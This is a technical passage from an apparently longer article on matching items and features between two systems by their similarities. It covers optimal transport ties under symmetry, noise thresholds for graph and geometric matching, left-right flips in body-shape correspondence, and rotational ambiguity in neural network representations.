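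With ε = 0.5, there are still two optimal couplings, with s at about 0.98 and 0.02. With ε = 0.9, the two values of s are about 0.76 and 0.24. From ε = 1 upwards, the even blend is the only optimal coupling.

More generally, Rioux and colleagues show that enough smoothing always leaves a single optimal coupling. Suppose an automorphism swaps mouse and vole. Applying it to the optimal coupling gives a coupling with the same smoothed cost. Because the optimum is unique, the two must be identical, so the coupling gives mouse and vole the same weight with every partner. A unique answer from a heavily smoothed solver is therefore no evidence that the match is unambiguous.

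A guarantee can require extreme smoothing. For 100 points on a unit sphere, matched to a rotated copy, Rioux and colleagues' condition required ε of about 2,815, although no squared mismatch exceeds 9.9. At that strength the penalty dominates, and the coupling is almost completely even. Takeda and Akagi used values of ε such as 0.004, the lowest they could set without numerical overflow. Weak smoothing keeps the couplings sharper, but the starting point again determines which one the solver returns, and Aramayo Carrasco and colleagues note that the smoothed procedure may not converge.

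### Using the symmetry for speed

A known symmetry can greatly reduce the computation. Takeda and Akagi consider structures made of K identical parts arranged in a cycle, such as a pattern that looks the same after a quarter turn (K = 4). They prove that if the starting coupling stays the same when both systems move one step around the cycle, the standard solvers can preserve this property at every later iteration, so only one of the K parts needs to be updated.

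On 100 pairs of sets with 2,000 points and tenfold symmetry, the method reduced the average time for conditional gradient from 16.8 to 0.64 seconds, with the same average distance. The solver with an entropy penalty sped up from 6.7 to 0.94 seconds. The method also helped with real shapes that were only roughly mirror-symmetric, such as butterflies and bottles, after Takeda and Akagi made them exactly symmetric. The distances then separated the classes of object better, because the ordinary solvers search a larger space and often reached worse solutions.

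The restriction still allows the solver to return a single tied answer instead of a blend. In the two-point example, every coupling has the required property, including the identity and the swap. On the weekday ring, the seven rotations are the only one-to-one matchings with this property, so the seven reflections are excluded. If the days of the second system are listed in reverse order, the true matching is a reflection, so the solver can't find it, although it can still find another perfect matching.

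Takeda and Akagi also note that their method handles only cyclic symmetry, requires K in advance, and can miss the best coupling, because some symmetric problems have no optimal coupling with the cyclic property. The speedup also provides no evidence about which tied matching is true.

### When the weights come from a sample

Ties also affect the statistics of the distance when a researcher has to estimate the weights. Suppose that 100 observations of the first system contain A 54 times and B 46 times, while 100 observations of the second contain X 47 times and Y 53 times. The true weights are all ½, so the true distance is zero. A mostly straight coupling must send at least 0.07 of the weight across, which gives an objective value of 0.13. A mostly crossed coupling needs to send only 0.01 of the weight straight, which gives the minimum value of 0.02. Sampling error makes the swap optimal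 here, and another sample could favour the identity.

Rioux, Goldfeld and Kato (2024), in *Limit Laws for Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment with Applications to Testing Graph Isomorphisms*, proved the first general results on such errors, for points in ordinary Euclidean space. The 2026 paper by Rioux and colleagues extended them to arbitrary finite structures. If GW<sub>n</sub> is the distance calculated from n observations of each system, then

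$$\sqrt{n}\left(\mathrm{GW}_n^2-\mathrm{GW}^2\right)\;\to\;\inf_{T\in\mathcal{T}^*}\;\sup_{(\varphi,\psi)\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{\varphi\cdot G+\psi\cdot G'\right\}$$

Here G and G′ are the random errors in the two sets of weights, scaled up by √n. The vectors φ and ψ contain one number per item, the rate at which the cost rises with that item's weight, and 𝒫<sub>T</sub> is the set of valid pairs (φ, ψ) for coupling T. The set 𝒯\* contains all optimal couplings. The formula takes an infimum over this set because, as in the example, the errors affect the cost of each optimal coupling differently, and the estimate follows the one whose cost ends up lowest.

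As a result, the errors generally don't follow a normal distribution. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the data, can also fail. Smoothing can restore a normal distribution if it leaves a single optimal coupling, but under an exact symmetry that coupling blends the tied matchings.

### Testing whether graphs are isomorphic

Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. Using the limit laws, a researcher with samples of graphs from two random sources can test a statistical version of isomorphism, namely whether the sources are the same after one fixed renaming of the nodes. The 2024 test by Rioux and colleagues assumes that the links within each graph are independent of each other. Their 2026 test treats each whole graph as a single item, so it doesn't need this assumption.

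Their experiment used three sources of five-node graphs. In the first, the presence of one link depended on another. The second was the same apart from new node names, and the third had the same link probabilities as the second but no such dependence. The 2024 method wrongly treated the first and third sources as isomorphic, however many graphs it received. With the 2026 method, this error fell towards zero as the sample grew.

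The test rejects isomorphism when the measured distance exceeds a threshold. Rioux and colleagues calculate this threshold as if there were only one optimal coupling, so they need to solve only linear problems. If only the identity relabelling preserves the similarities and weights, the threshold is exact for large samples. If there are other symmetries, taking the infimum over several couplings tends to make the measured distance smaller, so the threshold may be too high. The test then raises false alarms less often than its nominal rate, and it still detects any real difference once the sample is large enough.

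The 2026 test doesn't apply directly to graphs with four nodes because of an unwanted symmetry. The test measures the similarity of two graphs by their shared links and by the number of links at each node. With four nodes, exchanging the link 1–2 with the link 3–4 preserves all these similarities, but it turns the triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3 into a star centred on node 3, which no renaming of nodes can do. Adding an unconnected fifth node to every graph solves the problem.

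A test result doesn't identify the correct renaming, and if the source has symmetries, several renamings fit equally well. The limit laws don't help with two fixed, fully known graphs either, since there is no sampling error. For connected graphs with shortest-path distances, a coupling with an objective value of zero proves that the graphs are isomorphic. A solver may still return a positive value for isomorphic graphs, because it can miss a better coupling.

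### Left and right in shape matching

Matching scans of human bodies gives a real example of a near tie. The items to match are points on the body's surface, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path along the skin. These distances barely change when a person bends an arm, so they are useful for matching the same body in different poses. They also barely change when every point moves to its mirror image, so a map that swaps left and right fits almost as well as the true one.

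The flipped map is smooth, and it sends fingers to fingers, knees to knees and the nose to the nose. It places points near the midline almost correctly but puts the hands and feet on the wrong side. *Continuous and Orientation-preserving Correspondences via Functional Maps* (Ren, Poulenard and colleagues, 2018) made such errors visible by transferring a texture from one body to another. Two earlier methods flipped the body from left to right, and a third reversed only the torso.

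They also show a mixed answer. A method that starts from descriptors, numbers that summarise the shape of the surface around each point, cannot distinguish the left leg from the right. In one pair of bodies, the resulting map sent both legs to the left leg. This is worse than a complete flip because it leaves the right leg without a match.

Ren and colleagues used the orientation of the surface to resolve the ambiguity. For two directions v and w along the skin at a point, and the outward direction n, the sign of (v × w)·n shows whether the turn from v to w is anticlockwise or clockwise when seen from outside. The true map preserves this sign and the mirror map reverses it. The distances along the skin don't determine which side is outside, so the outward direction adds information. From the same descriptors, they could produce the true map by requiring the sign to stay the same, or the mirror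 map by requiring it to reverse.

Later methods use similar evidence in other ways. *Complex Functional Maps* (2021) describes a class of maps that always preserve orientation and corrects an existing map by projecting it onto that class. *Symmetry Informative and Agnostic Feature Disentanglement for 3D Shapes* (2026) uses a feature at each surface point that distinguishes left from right. *SGSoft* (2026) adds semantic cues and also separates front from back.

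As on the weekday ring, orientation can rule out reflections but not rotations, such as turning an idealised octopus with eight identical arms so that each arm takes the next one's place. Ovsjanikov, Mérigot and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Matching via Quotient Spaces*, handle such cases by treating all the points that the symmetry exchanges as a single point. They find one map between the reduced shapes and then expand it into several full maps, eight for a pair of octopus models. The method needs no known pairs of points, and it returns the tied maps together instead of choosing one.

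Researchers can also account for the symmetry when they score a result. *Category-Level 3D Correspondence in Camera Space via Morphable Object Priors* (2026) counts a predicted point as correct if it coincides with any symmetric equivalent of the right one. This makes sense for a plain round bottle, where the points around the rim are interchangeable. For a human body it would hide every left-right flip, so the score is informative only if the researcher doesn't need to tell left from right. A feature matcher could do the same with the animals, reporting that mouse and vole correspond to P and R as a pair without specifying which matches which.

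## Near-symmetries and noise

In measured data, a mouse and a vole almost never have exactly the same distances to every other animal. One is usually a little closer to the owl, so the true matching and the one that swaps the mouse and the vole do not fit equally well. Whether the true matching fits better depends on how large this difference is compared with the errors in the distances.

### The cost of a relabelling

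A near-symmetry is a relabelling that changes the similarities only slightly. For a relabelling σ of the items of D, the size of the change is

$$c(\sigma)=\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij}-D_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}\right)^2$$

An automorphism has a cost of 0. If the vole in the animal example is at distance 6 from the owl instead of 7, swapping mouse and vole has a cost of 4, and swapping fox and owl has a cost of 40.

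If the second system is an exact copy of the first, c(σ) is how much better the true matching fits than the relabelled one. If both matrices contain independent errors that average to zero, c(σ) is still the average difference in fit, but the difference for any single pair of matrices varies around this average. A relabelling σ is a near-symmetry when this variation is comparable to c(σ) or larger.

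### Two features and a landmark

Suppose two features, L and R, differ only in their distance to a third feature, the landmark, with L farther away by g. The researcher has matched the landmark correctly and only needs to decide which of two features in the second system corresponds to L. The measured distances to the landmark are a<sub>L</sub> and a<sub>R</sub> in the first system and b<sub>L</sub> and b<sub>R</sub> in the second. Each is the true distance plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s.

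The score ℒ counts every pair of items twice, so swapping L and R changes it by

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{swap})-\mathcal{L}(\text{true})=4\,(a_L-a_R)(b_L-b_R)$$

The true matching therefore wins when the two measured gaps have the same sign, even if errors have reversed the gap in both systems.

Each measured gap has mean g and standard deviation √2·s, because it contains two errors. It is positive with probability p = Φ(g/(√2·s)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The two gaps have the same sign with probability p² + (1 − p)².

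| Gap g | Probability that one measured gap is positive | Probability that the true matching wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5s | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| s | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 2s | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 3s | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When the gap is only as large as the measurement error, one landmark is thus only a little better than tossing a coin. Several landmarks together do much better because their products add up. With fifty landmarks that each have a gap of s and independent errors, the sum of the products has mean 50s² and standard deviation 20s². The probability that this sum is positive, and so that the true matching wins, is above 0.99.

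Smaller gaps require far more landmarks. Reaching a probability of 0.99 takes about 43 landmarks when g = s, about 430 when g = s/2 and about 220,000 when g = s/10. If one of the two systems had no measurement error, about 1,100 landmarks would be enough when g = s/10. With errors in both systems, the number grows roughly as (s/g)⁴ for small gaps, and with errors in only one it grows as (s/g)².

Near-duplicate dictionary elements can fall into this range. In the earlier example, where two elements had a cosine similarity of 0.97, their similarities to an unrelated element typically differed by about 0.009. If each similarity had an independent error of 0.05 in both systems, a researcher would need more than 20,000 unrelated elements to tell the two apart with a probability of 0.99. The Pythia-160M dictionary had only 12,288 elements.

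Landmarks that are equally far from L and R make the true matching less likely to win, since each adds only a product of two errors to the sum. With one landmark at a gap of 3s, the true matching wins with probability 0.97. Adding fifty equidistant landmarks lowers this to about 0.72. The score gives all distances equal weight, so noise from the uninformative distances can outweigh the difference at the one informative landmark.

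### Unique but arbitrary

When g = 0, L and R are exactly interchangeable. With independent errors in both systems, the measured gaps are almost never exactly zero, so there is a single best matching, but it is the true one only half the time. (With errors in only one system, the tie would remain.)

The same happens with larger symmetries. If two perfectly regular weekday rings have independent errors in all their distances, one matching will score best. But each of the 14 matchings that tied without the errors is equally likely to score best, so the best one is correct with probability at most 1/14. A unique optimum is therefore no evidence that the matching is correct. A solver that returns the same matching from every random start has probably found the optimum, but the optimum may still be arbitrary.

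More careful measurement doesn't always help either. Suppose one model places L slightly farther from the landmark than R, and another model, trained on different data, does the opposite. Both differences are real and would reappear with new prompts. But the best-fitting match incorrectly pairs L in one model with R in the other, and does so more reliably as the measurements improve. For matching, a difference found in only one model is noise, however stable it is. Only deviations from symmetry that both systems share help identify the correct match. The irregular 13% of the variation in the Wikipedia statistics for the months could identify January only if the second system deviated from the regular pattern in the same way.

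### A threshold for independent similarities

Wu, Xu and Yu (2022), in *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching*, calculated how much shared variation is enough to match a whole set of items in an idealised model. In this model, each similarity in the first system is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and has correlation ρ with the corresponding similarity in the second. If both systems measure a shared quantity with variance v and add independent errors, each with variance s², then ρ = v/(v + s²).

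The result is a sharp threshold at

$$\rho^2=\frac{4\log n}{n}$$

If ρ² is above this value by any fixed percentage, the best-scoring matching is exactly the true one with probability tending to one as n grows. If ρ² is below it by any fixed percentage, no method can correctly match even a small fixed fraction of the items.

Wu and colleagues explain the threshold by counting information. There are n! possible matchings, so identifying one takes log n! nats, or roughly n log n. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Each pair of corresponding similarities provides at most ½ log(1/(1 − ρ²)) nats, which is about ρ²/2 when ρ is small. The roughly n²/2 pairs therefore provide at most about n²ρ²/4 nats in total, which equals n log n at the threshold. This total grows faster with n than n log n does, so larger sets tolerate more noise. The counting argument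 only rules out matching nearly all items below the threshold, and ruling out partial success took a longer proof.

| Items n | Threshold correlation | Error variance at the threshold, relative to shared variance | Best correlation between unrelated matrices (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.15 |

The last column estimates the highest correlation a researcher would find by searching all n! matchings between two unrelated matrices. The estimate is the correlation that only about one matching in n! would reach by chance. For example, matching two unrelated sets of 100 items could produce a correlation of 0.37, which may look like a good result. For large n the estimate approaches the threshold, so under the theorem the true matching must in effect have a higher correlation than the best accidental one. *The Phantom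 Alignment Strength Conjecture* (2021) uses the term "phantom alignment strength" in discussing this problem and looks for a practical way to decide when a match is strong enough to be meaningful.

Swaps like that of L and R lead to the same threshold. In this model, a given swap scores higher than the true matching with a probability of about e<sup>−nρ²/2</sup>. There are about n²/2 possible swaps, so the expected number that score higher falls toward zero once ρ² exceeds 4 log n/n. Wu and colleagues identify such swaps as the bottleneck for exact recovery. The smallest errors thus disappear at the same correlation at which any success becomes possible, so the share of correct matches jumps from almost none to all.

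The formula is meant for large sets and is unreliable for small ones. For eight items, it gives a threshold correlation above 1, even though two identical matrices of this kind are easy to match perfectly. A more serious limitation is that it assumes independent entries. In the model, each new item's similarities to any two existing items differ by a random amount, so every pair becomes easier to distinguish as items are added. But most new animals would be about equally far from a mouse and a vole, so adding them would do little to distinguish the two. A large set can therefore be far above the threshold on average and still contain pairs that cannot be told apart by their similarities.

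### Failure without any symmetry

When each similarity is a link that is either present or absent, exact recovery can fail even when the systems' shared structure has no symmetry. Wu and colleagues consider a parent graph of n nodes in which each pair is linked with probability p. Two observed graphs each independently keep each link with probability s. The shared graph contains the links that both keep, about nps² per node on average.

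By Wright's theorem, the shared graph almost certainly has no symmetry once this average is slightly above log n. But if p stays below 1 by a fixed margin, exact recovery requires

$$nps^2\left(1-\sqrt{p}\right)^2>\log n$$

If the parent graph links a quarter of all pairs, exact recovery requires four times as many shared links as asymmetry does. For a thousand nodes, that is about 28 per node instead of 7. Between these two values, the shared graph is asymmetric but exact recovery still fails.

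The cause is the links that only one graph kept. Swapping two nodes destroys some agreement among the shared links, but it can line up a link found only in the first graph with one found only in the second. If these accidental gains make up for the losses, the swap scores at least as well as the true matching. The gains matter less as the parent graph becomes sparser, and the requirement then returns to log n, consistent with Cullina and Kiyavash's result.

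The shared graph can have symmetries even when both observed graphs are asymmetric. Take a thousand nodes with p = 0.1 and s = 0.2. Each observed graph has about 20 links per node, so it is almost certainly asymmetric. The shared graph has only about 4 links per node, and around 18 nodes have none. Each of these nodes may have a distinctive pattern of links in both observed graphs, but the two patterns have no links in common.

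In sparse graphs, there is also a range of noise levels at which a method can match some fixed fraction of the nodes but not nearly all of them, so matching does not always jump from failure to near-complete success. Ding and Du (2022), in *Matching recovery threshold for correlated random graphs*, found the exact point at which partial matching becomes possible.

### Points in a space of few dimensions

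Similarities between features are not independent. If features are points in a space and two of them are close together, they are nearly the same distance from any third feature. In *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied two systems of n points. The points in the first are drawn from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The second contains the same points in an unknown order, with an independent error of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. The researcher sees only the inner products or distances between points in the same system.

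When d is much smaller than log n, the requirements are:

- to match all items, σ must be much smaller than n<sup>−2/d</sup>
- to match all but a vanishing fraction, σ must be much smaller than n<sup>−1/d</sup>

These two scales correspond to distances between neighbours. Among n points in d dimensions, a typical point is a distance of order n<sup>−1/d</sup> from its nearest neighbour. The closest pair in the whole set is only about n<sup>−2/d</sup> apart, because there are about n² pairs and each is within distance r with probability proportional to r<sup>d</sup>. For a thousand points in a plane, the typical distance is about 0.03 and the smallest is about 0.001. Once the error is as large as the distance between two points, swapping them is a near-symmetry.

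Wang and colleagues use such swaps to prove that recovery fails when the number of dimensions is fixed and there is too much noise. They find many separate pairs whose swap fits the data at least as well as the true matching. Any combination of these swaps also fits at least as well, so a hundred pairs give 2¹⁰⁰ matchings that are no worse than the true one.

They also prove that the same limits apply when the researcher sees the coordinates themselves, with no unknown rotation between the systems. The difficulty here therefore comes from the noise, and reducing the points to their similarities adds little to it.

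### Near the right partner

These thresholds count a match as wrong even if it is only slightly off. Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, compare two ways of scoring a proposed matching π against the true one, π\*. The overlap is the fraction of items with the right partner. The transport cost is the average squared distance between the partner an item gets and the partner it should have:

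$$c^2(\pi,\pi^*)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left\|x_{\pi(i)}-x_{\pi^*(i)}\right\|^2$$

A random matching has a transport cost of about 2d. Even and colleagues prove that in low dimensions a matching can achieve a small fraction of this cost if σ is small compared with 1/√d, regardless of the number of points. For a thousand points in a plane, σ needs to be small compared with 0.7 to achieve this, but small compared with 0.03 to identify most partners. Between these values, a method can match nearly every item to a point close to its true partner without identifying the exact partner.

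Their method first estimates the rotation between the two systems. It counts the points in narrow cones facing many directions and chooses the rotation that makes the two sets of counts agree most closely. It then pairs each point with a nearby point in the other system. The number of directions to check grows exponentially with d, so the method serves as a proof of what is possible and is not a practical algorithm.

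The method works even though a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions looks the same after every rotation. The counts differ between directions only by chance, depending on which points were drawn. Both systems contain the same points, so they share these chance differences. If each system had a separate sample, the differences would be unrelated and the rotation would remain undetermined. Such guarantees therefore don't carry over to, say, a text model and a vision model that have learned about different sets of animals.

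The appropriate score depends on what the matching is for. Confusing mouse with vole hardly matters if a researcher wants to know which region of a vision model represents small mammals, but it matters a great deal if they want to switch off the vole feature and leave the mouse feature alone.

### Many dimensions

When d is much larger than log n, no item has close neighbours. Even and colleagues show that the two scores are then equivalent up to constant factors, so a method can't get the neighbourhoods right while getting the partners wrong.

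In *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions*, Wee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this for systems that share a coordinate frame. They write the error variance as σ² = d/(b log n), so a larger b means less noise. If b is above 2, a method can match all but a vanishing fraction of the items. If b is below 2, no method can match any fixed fraction, and any estimate of where the true partners lie is about as poor as one that ignores the correspondence. For a thousand points in 768 dimensions, b = 2 corresponds to errors about 7.5 times as large as the spread of the points in each coordinate, so matching can succeed despite a lot of noise when the noise is independent across many dimensions.

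At an equivalent noise level with b between 1.5 and 2, two noisy copies give no useful information about the match, but Wee and colleagues prove that a fairly simple algorithm can match nearly everything with three copies. A proposed triple must agree in all three pairwise comparisons, which makes accidental agreement rarer. This suggests that matching several models jointly could succeed where matching two of them fails. Joint matching would not remove an exact symmetry that all the models share, because every copy would have the same ambiguity.

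Similarities alone do not determine the rotation between the systems. *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* (Niu, Schramm and Xu, 2026) shows that exact recovery is still possible if ρ², the squared correlation between corresponding points, is at least a constant times the larger of (log n)/d and √((log n)/n). The correlation between the similarities is then about ρ², so their squared correlation is about ρ⁴. When d is large enough that √((log n)/n) is the larger term, the condition requires this squared correlation to exceed a multiple of (log n)/n, as in the model with independent entries. Dependence between the similarities thus matters less as the number of dimensions grows.

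Finding the matching is harder than showing that the data determine it. The bound above assumes a search for the best of all n! matchings. The fast algorithm by Niu and colleagues needs ρ² above about 0.58, however large n is. *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has since given an algorithm that works at any fixed positive correlation, provided that d is at least a sufficiently high power of log n. This algorithm uses only whether each similarity is above a cutoff. Rounding made the weekday ring exactly symmetric, but it does much less harm to random points in many dimensions.

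This algorithm is fast only in the sense that its running time is a power of n. It starts from K correct pairs, which it finds by trying every possible choice of partners for K items. Its running time grows roughly as n<sup>K+2</sup>. In a simplified calculation, Huang and colleagues find that K must exceed 1/r⁴, where r is the correlation between corresponding links. At r = 0.3, that means at least 124 pairs and a running time of about n<sup>126</sup>. Knowing a few pairs in advance would remove most of this computation (see *Breaking ties with known pairs*).

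These results all assume points scattered at random with equal spread in every direction. Learned features form clusters, rings and near-duplicates, so the thresholds are a guide to how noise, dimension and set size interact, but they cannot predict whether two particular models will match. *Matching experiments without labels* covers tests on real embeddings.

### Noise from a limited sample

The noise often comes from estimating the similarities with too little data. Han, Rigollet and Stepaniants (2023), in *Covariance alignment*, study two datasets that record the same d features in an unknown order and on different observations. Their example is two medical studies that measure the same unnamed compounds in different patients. Two recordings of the same neurons during different inputs would pose the same problem. The researcher estimates the covariance between every pair of features in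 each dataset, then tries to reorder the features so that the two covariance matrices match.

If the features are all uncorrelated and have equal variance, no amount of data is enough to recover the correct matching. Han and colleagues therefore measure the error of a proposed matching by how much it changes the true covariance matrix Σ, not by the number of wrong pairs. In the notation used here, this error is the square root of c(σ). Swapping two interchangeable features gives no error, and swapping two nearly interchangeable ones gives a small error.

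With the largest eigenvalue of Σ at most 1 and m and n observations in the two datasets, an average error of at most ε requires, up to constant factors,

$$\min(m,n)\ \ge\ \frac{d\log d}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad mn\ \ge\ \frac{d^3\log d}{\varepsilon^4}$$

They prove that no method can do better in general, and that the best Gromov-Wasserstein matching reaches this limit. For datasets of equal size, the second condition requires about √(d³ log d)/ε² observations in each. Leaving out ε and the constants, this is about 83,000 for a thousand features. If the researcher already knew the true covariances of one system, about 7,000 observations of the other would be enough. As with L and R, matching is much harder when both systems are uncertain than when only one is. Estimating the whole covariance matrix to the same accuracy would take about a million observations, so the match can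 become clear long before the individual covariances do.

Finding the best matching is again NP-hard, so Han and colleagues tested a practical solver with an entropy penalty. They used random covariance matrices and compared it with a commercial solver that searched the permutations directly. The commercial solver often found the exact matching when there were few features, but its answers were essentially random once there were about a hundred. The solver with the entropy penalty still reached small errors with a thousand features within seconds, and the amount of data it needed grew with d at about the predicted rate.

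Another of their experiments shows that a matching can have a small error and still be wrong. They used 50 features in a line, with a covariance that depends only on how far apart two features are. With a thousand observations in each dataset, the solver recovered the covariance matrix almost perfectly. But this matrix stays the same when the order of the features is reversed, so the solver could have matched all 50 features wrongly, in reverse order, with exactly the same error as the true matching.

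## Rotations leave feature directions open

Many comparisons between networks, or between networks and brains, give both systems the same stimuli but check only whether each pair of stimuli is as similar in one system as in the other. These similarities can match perfectly even if no neuron in one system has a counterpart in the other.

### Why a rotation preserves the similarities

Let X and Y hold the activations of two networks, with one row per stimulus and one column per feature, so that XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the stimulus similarities. An orthogonal matrix Q is one with QQᵀ = I, and multiplying by it rotates or reflects the activation vectors. If Y = XQ, then

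$$YY^\top=XQQ^\top X^\top=XX^\top$$

so every rotation or reflection leaves the stimulus similarities unchanged.

The converse also holds. Suppose XXᵀ = YYᵀ, and take any weighted sum of the stimuli, with weights c. Its activation vector is Xᵀc in the first network and Yᵀc in the second, and both have the same length:

$$\|X^\top c\|^2=c^\top XX^\top c=c^\top YY^\top c=\|Y^\top c\|^2$$

The linear map that sends each Xᵀc to Yᵀc therefore preserves lengths and angles, and it extends to a rotation or reflection of the whole space. If the networks have different numbers of features, one can first add columns of zeros to the smaller matrix. If Euclidean distances match instead of inner products, the only extra freedom is a shift of all the points together.

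In neuroscience, a neuron's tuning is how its response depends on the stimulus. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that tuning determines the geometry of a representation, but that different sets of tuned neurons can produce the same geometry. Researchers can therefore use stimulus similarity to compare brains and models whose neurons have no known correspondence. Rotating the responses X by Q also preserves everything a linear readout can use, because if the weights w read brightness from X, the weights Qᵀw read the same values from XQ.

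### Size and brightness

Suppose one network has one neuron for size and another for brightness. A second network has neurons u and v, whose axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so that u = (size + brightness)/√2 and v = (brightness − size)/√2.

| Object | Size | Brightness | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, dark | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| large, dark | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| small, bright | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
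| large, bright | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

In both networks, objects that differ in one property are at distance 2 and objects that differ in both are at distance 2.83, so the stimulus similarities match exactly. But u responds most to large bright objects and v to small bright ones, and every correlation between neurons in different networks is 0.71 or −0.71. If sign is ignored, both ways of pairing the neurons fit equally well, and neither pairs neurons that represent the same feature.

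A researcher who has kept the activations can still estimate Q and use it to translate any direction in one network into its counterpart in the other. Size, for example, is the direction (u − v)/√2 in the second network. But Q does not determine which directions to choose, since infinitely many other pairs of perpendicular directions have the same geometry as size and brightness.

### What the similarities do determine

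The columns of X span a subspace that contains every pattern of values a linear readout can produce across the stimuli. This subspace is the same for X and XQ, and the stimulus similarities determine it.

They can also single out particular directions, the principal axes. The first principal axis is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the earlier ones. After subtracting each feature's mean, one can write X = USVᵀ, where V contains the principal axes and US the position of every stimulus along them. Then

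$$XX^\top=US^2U^\top$$

V no longer appears, so the similarities do not determine which combination of neurons forms each axis. They still determine the positions US, up to the sign of each axis, when the variances in S² are all different. The principal axes of the two networks then match in order of variance.

Principal axes can recover the original features. If size takes the values −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, it has variance 4, and brightness has variance 1. Neurons u and v then each have variance 2.5, and their correlation is −0.6. The principal axes of the second network are exactly the size and brightness directions.

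When the variances are equal, as in the original example, every direction has the same variance, so any perpendicular pair can serve as principal axes. Nearly equal variances make the axes unstable. If the features have variances a and b and covariance c in the sample, the principal axes turn away from the feature directions by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b). With 100 stimuli and variances of 1.1 and 1, a typical chance covariance of 0.1 turns them by about 32 degrees. With variances of 4 and 1, the typical turn is about 4 degrees. Two networks that process the same stimuli share this chance covariance, so their axes may match each other but not size and brightness.

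Principal axes may not be the features of interest, even when they are stable. Suppose size and brightness have equal variances but larger objects tend to be brighter. The principal axes are then u and v, however weak the correlation. Both networks would have these same axes, but each axis would mix size and brightness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, points out that principal axes must be perpendicular, while the underlying features often correlate or overlap. It cites benchmarks in which principal component analysis did worse than most baselines at detecting concepts and steering models.

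Variance is also a poor guide to what a network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by an easy, linear feature and by a hard, nonlinear one. The network classified new inputs perfectly by both features, but the easy one explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. The leading principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature and showed no clear effect of the hard one. Stimulus similarity had the same bias, so networks trained on both tasks looked much like networks trained on only the easy one.

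### Rotated axes in real networks

A network can compute the same function after its internal vectors are rotated, provided its weights are adjusted to match. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, passes a vector called the residual stream from block to block. Suppose a block calculates W<sub>out</sub>σ(W<sub>in</sub>x), where σ is a nonlinear function. If a rotation Q turns x into Qx, one can replace W<sub>in</sub> with W<sub>in</sub>Qᵀ and W<sub>out</sub> with QW<sub>out</sub>. The two rotations then cancel before σ, and the block's output is rotated by Q, so the next block can be adjusted in the same way. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this invariance to compress language models. The invariance depends on a normalisation step that divides by the vector's length, which no rotation changes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that another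 common step, LayerNorm, breaks the full invariance because it subtracts the mean over the coordinates and so treats one direction differently.

Training could still favour particular axes. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this in the residual streams of 12 language models. They gave the models 627 sentences, matched each unit of one model to the most strongly correlated unit of another, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They then rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the matching. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. Rotating the axes to fit the other model as well as possible gave much higher correlations than the original axes. The advantage of the original axes over randomly rotated ones was close to zero in untrained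 models and grew during training.

Vision networks have more distinctive axes than language models. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that image classifiers trained from different random starts matched significantly better in their original axes than after a rotation. According to de Varda and colleagues, later work found that in vision and hearing networks, matching in the original axes came much closer to matching under the best rotation than it did in language models.

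In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy of the language model Pythia-70m and applied it to another copy, trained from a different random start. Without a correction for the rotation between the copies, the autoencoder reconstructed the second copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single fitted rotation, it worked almost as well as on its own model. McCann concludes that the copies differ by a uniformly random rotation, partly because the fitted rotation was as far from the identity matrix as a random one would be. That distance is weak evidence for mixed axes, because a random reordering of the axes, which would leave every neuron with an exact partner, is almost as far from the identity. In 512 dimensions, the typical distance is 31.97 for a random reordering and 32.0 for a random rotation. The comparison by de Varda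 and colleagues is more informative because they looked for partners directly, and it suggests that most of the difference between language models comes from mixing the axes rather than reordering them.

### One function with several geometries

In the examples so far, the geometry was the same but the features differed. The geometry, measured by the similarities between stimulus representations, can also differ between two networks that perform the same task equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) identify symmetries among the stimuli as one cause of this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*.

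In the simplest example, four neurons encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by any angle φ gives another code. Subtracting the responses of opposite neurons recovers the stimulus perfectly for every φ, so all these codes are equally good.

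Four test stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate a different neuron when φ = 0, so the similarity between any two of them is 0. When φ = 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at a level of 0.71. Neighbouring stimuli share one active neuron, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. In general, the similarity between neighbours is sin φ cos φ. Turning the preferred directions rotates the stimulus space, but it does not rotate the activation space because the neurons can't respond negatively.

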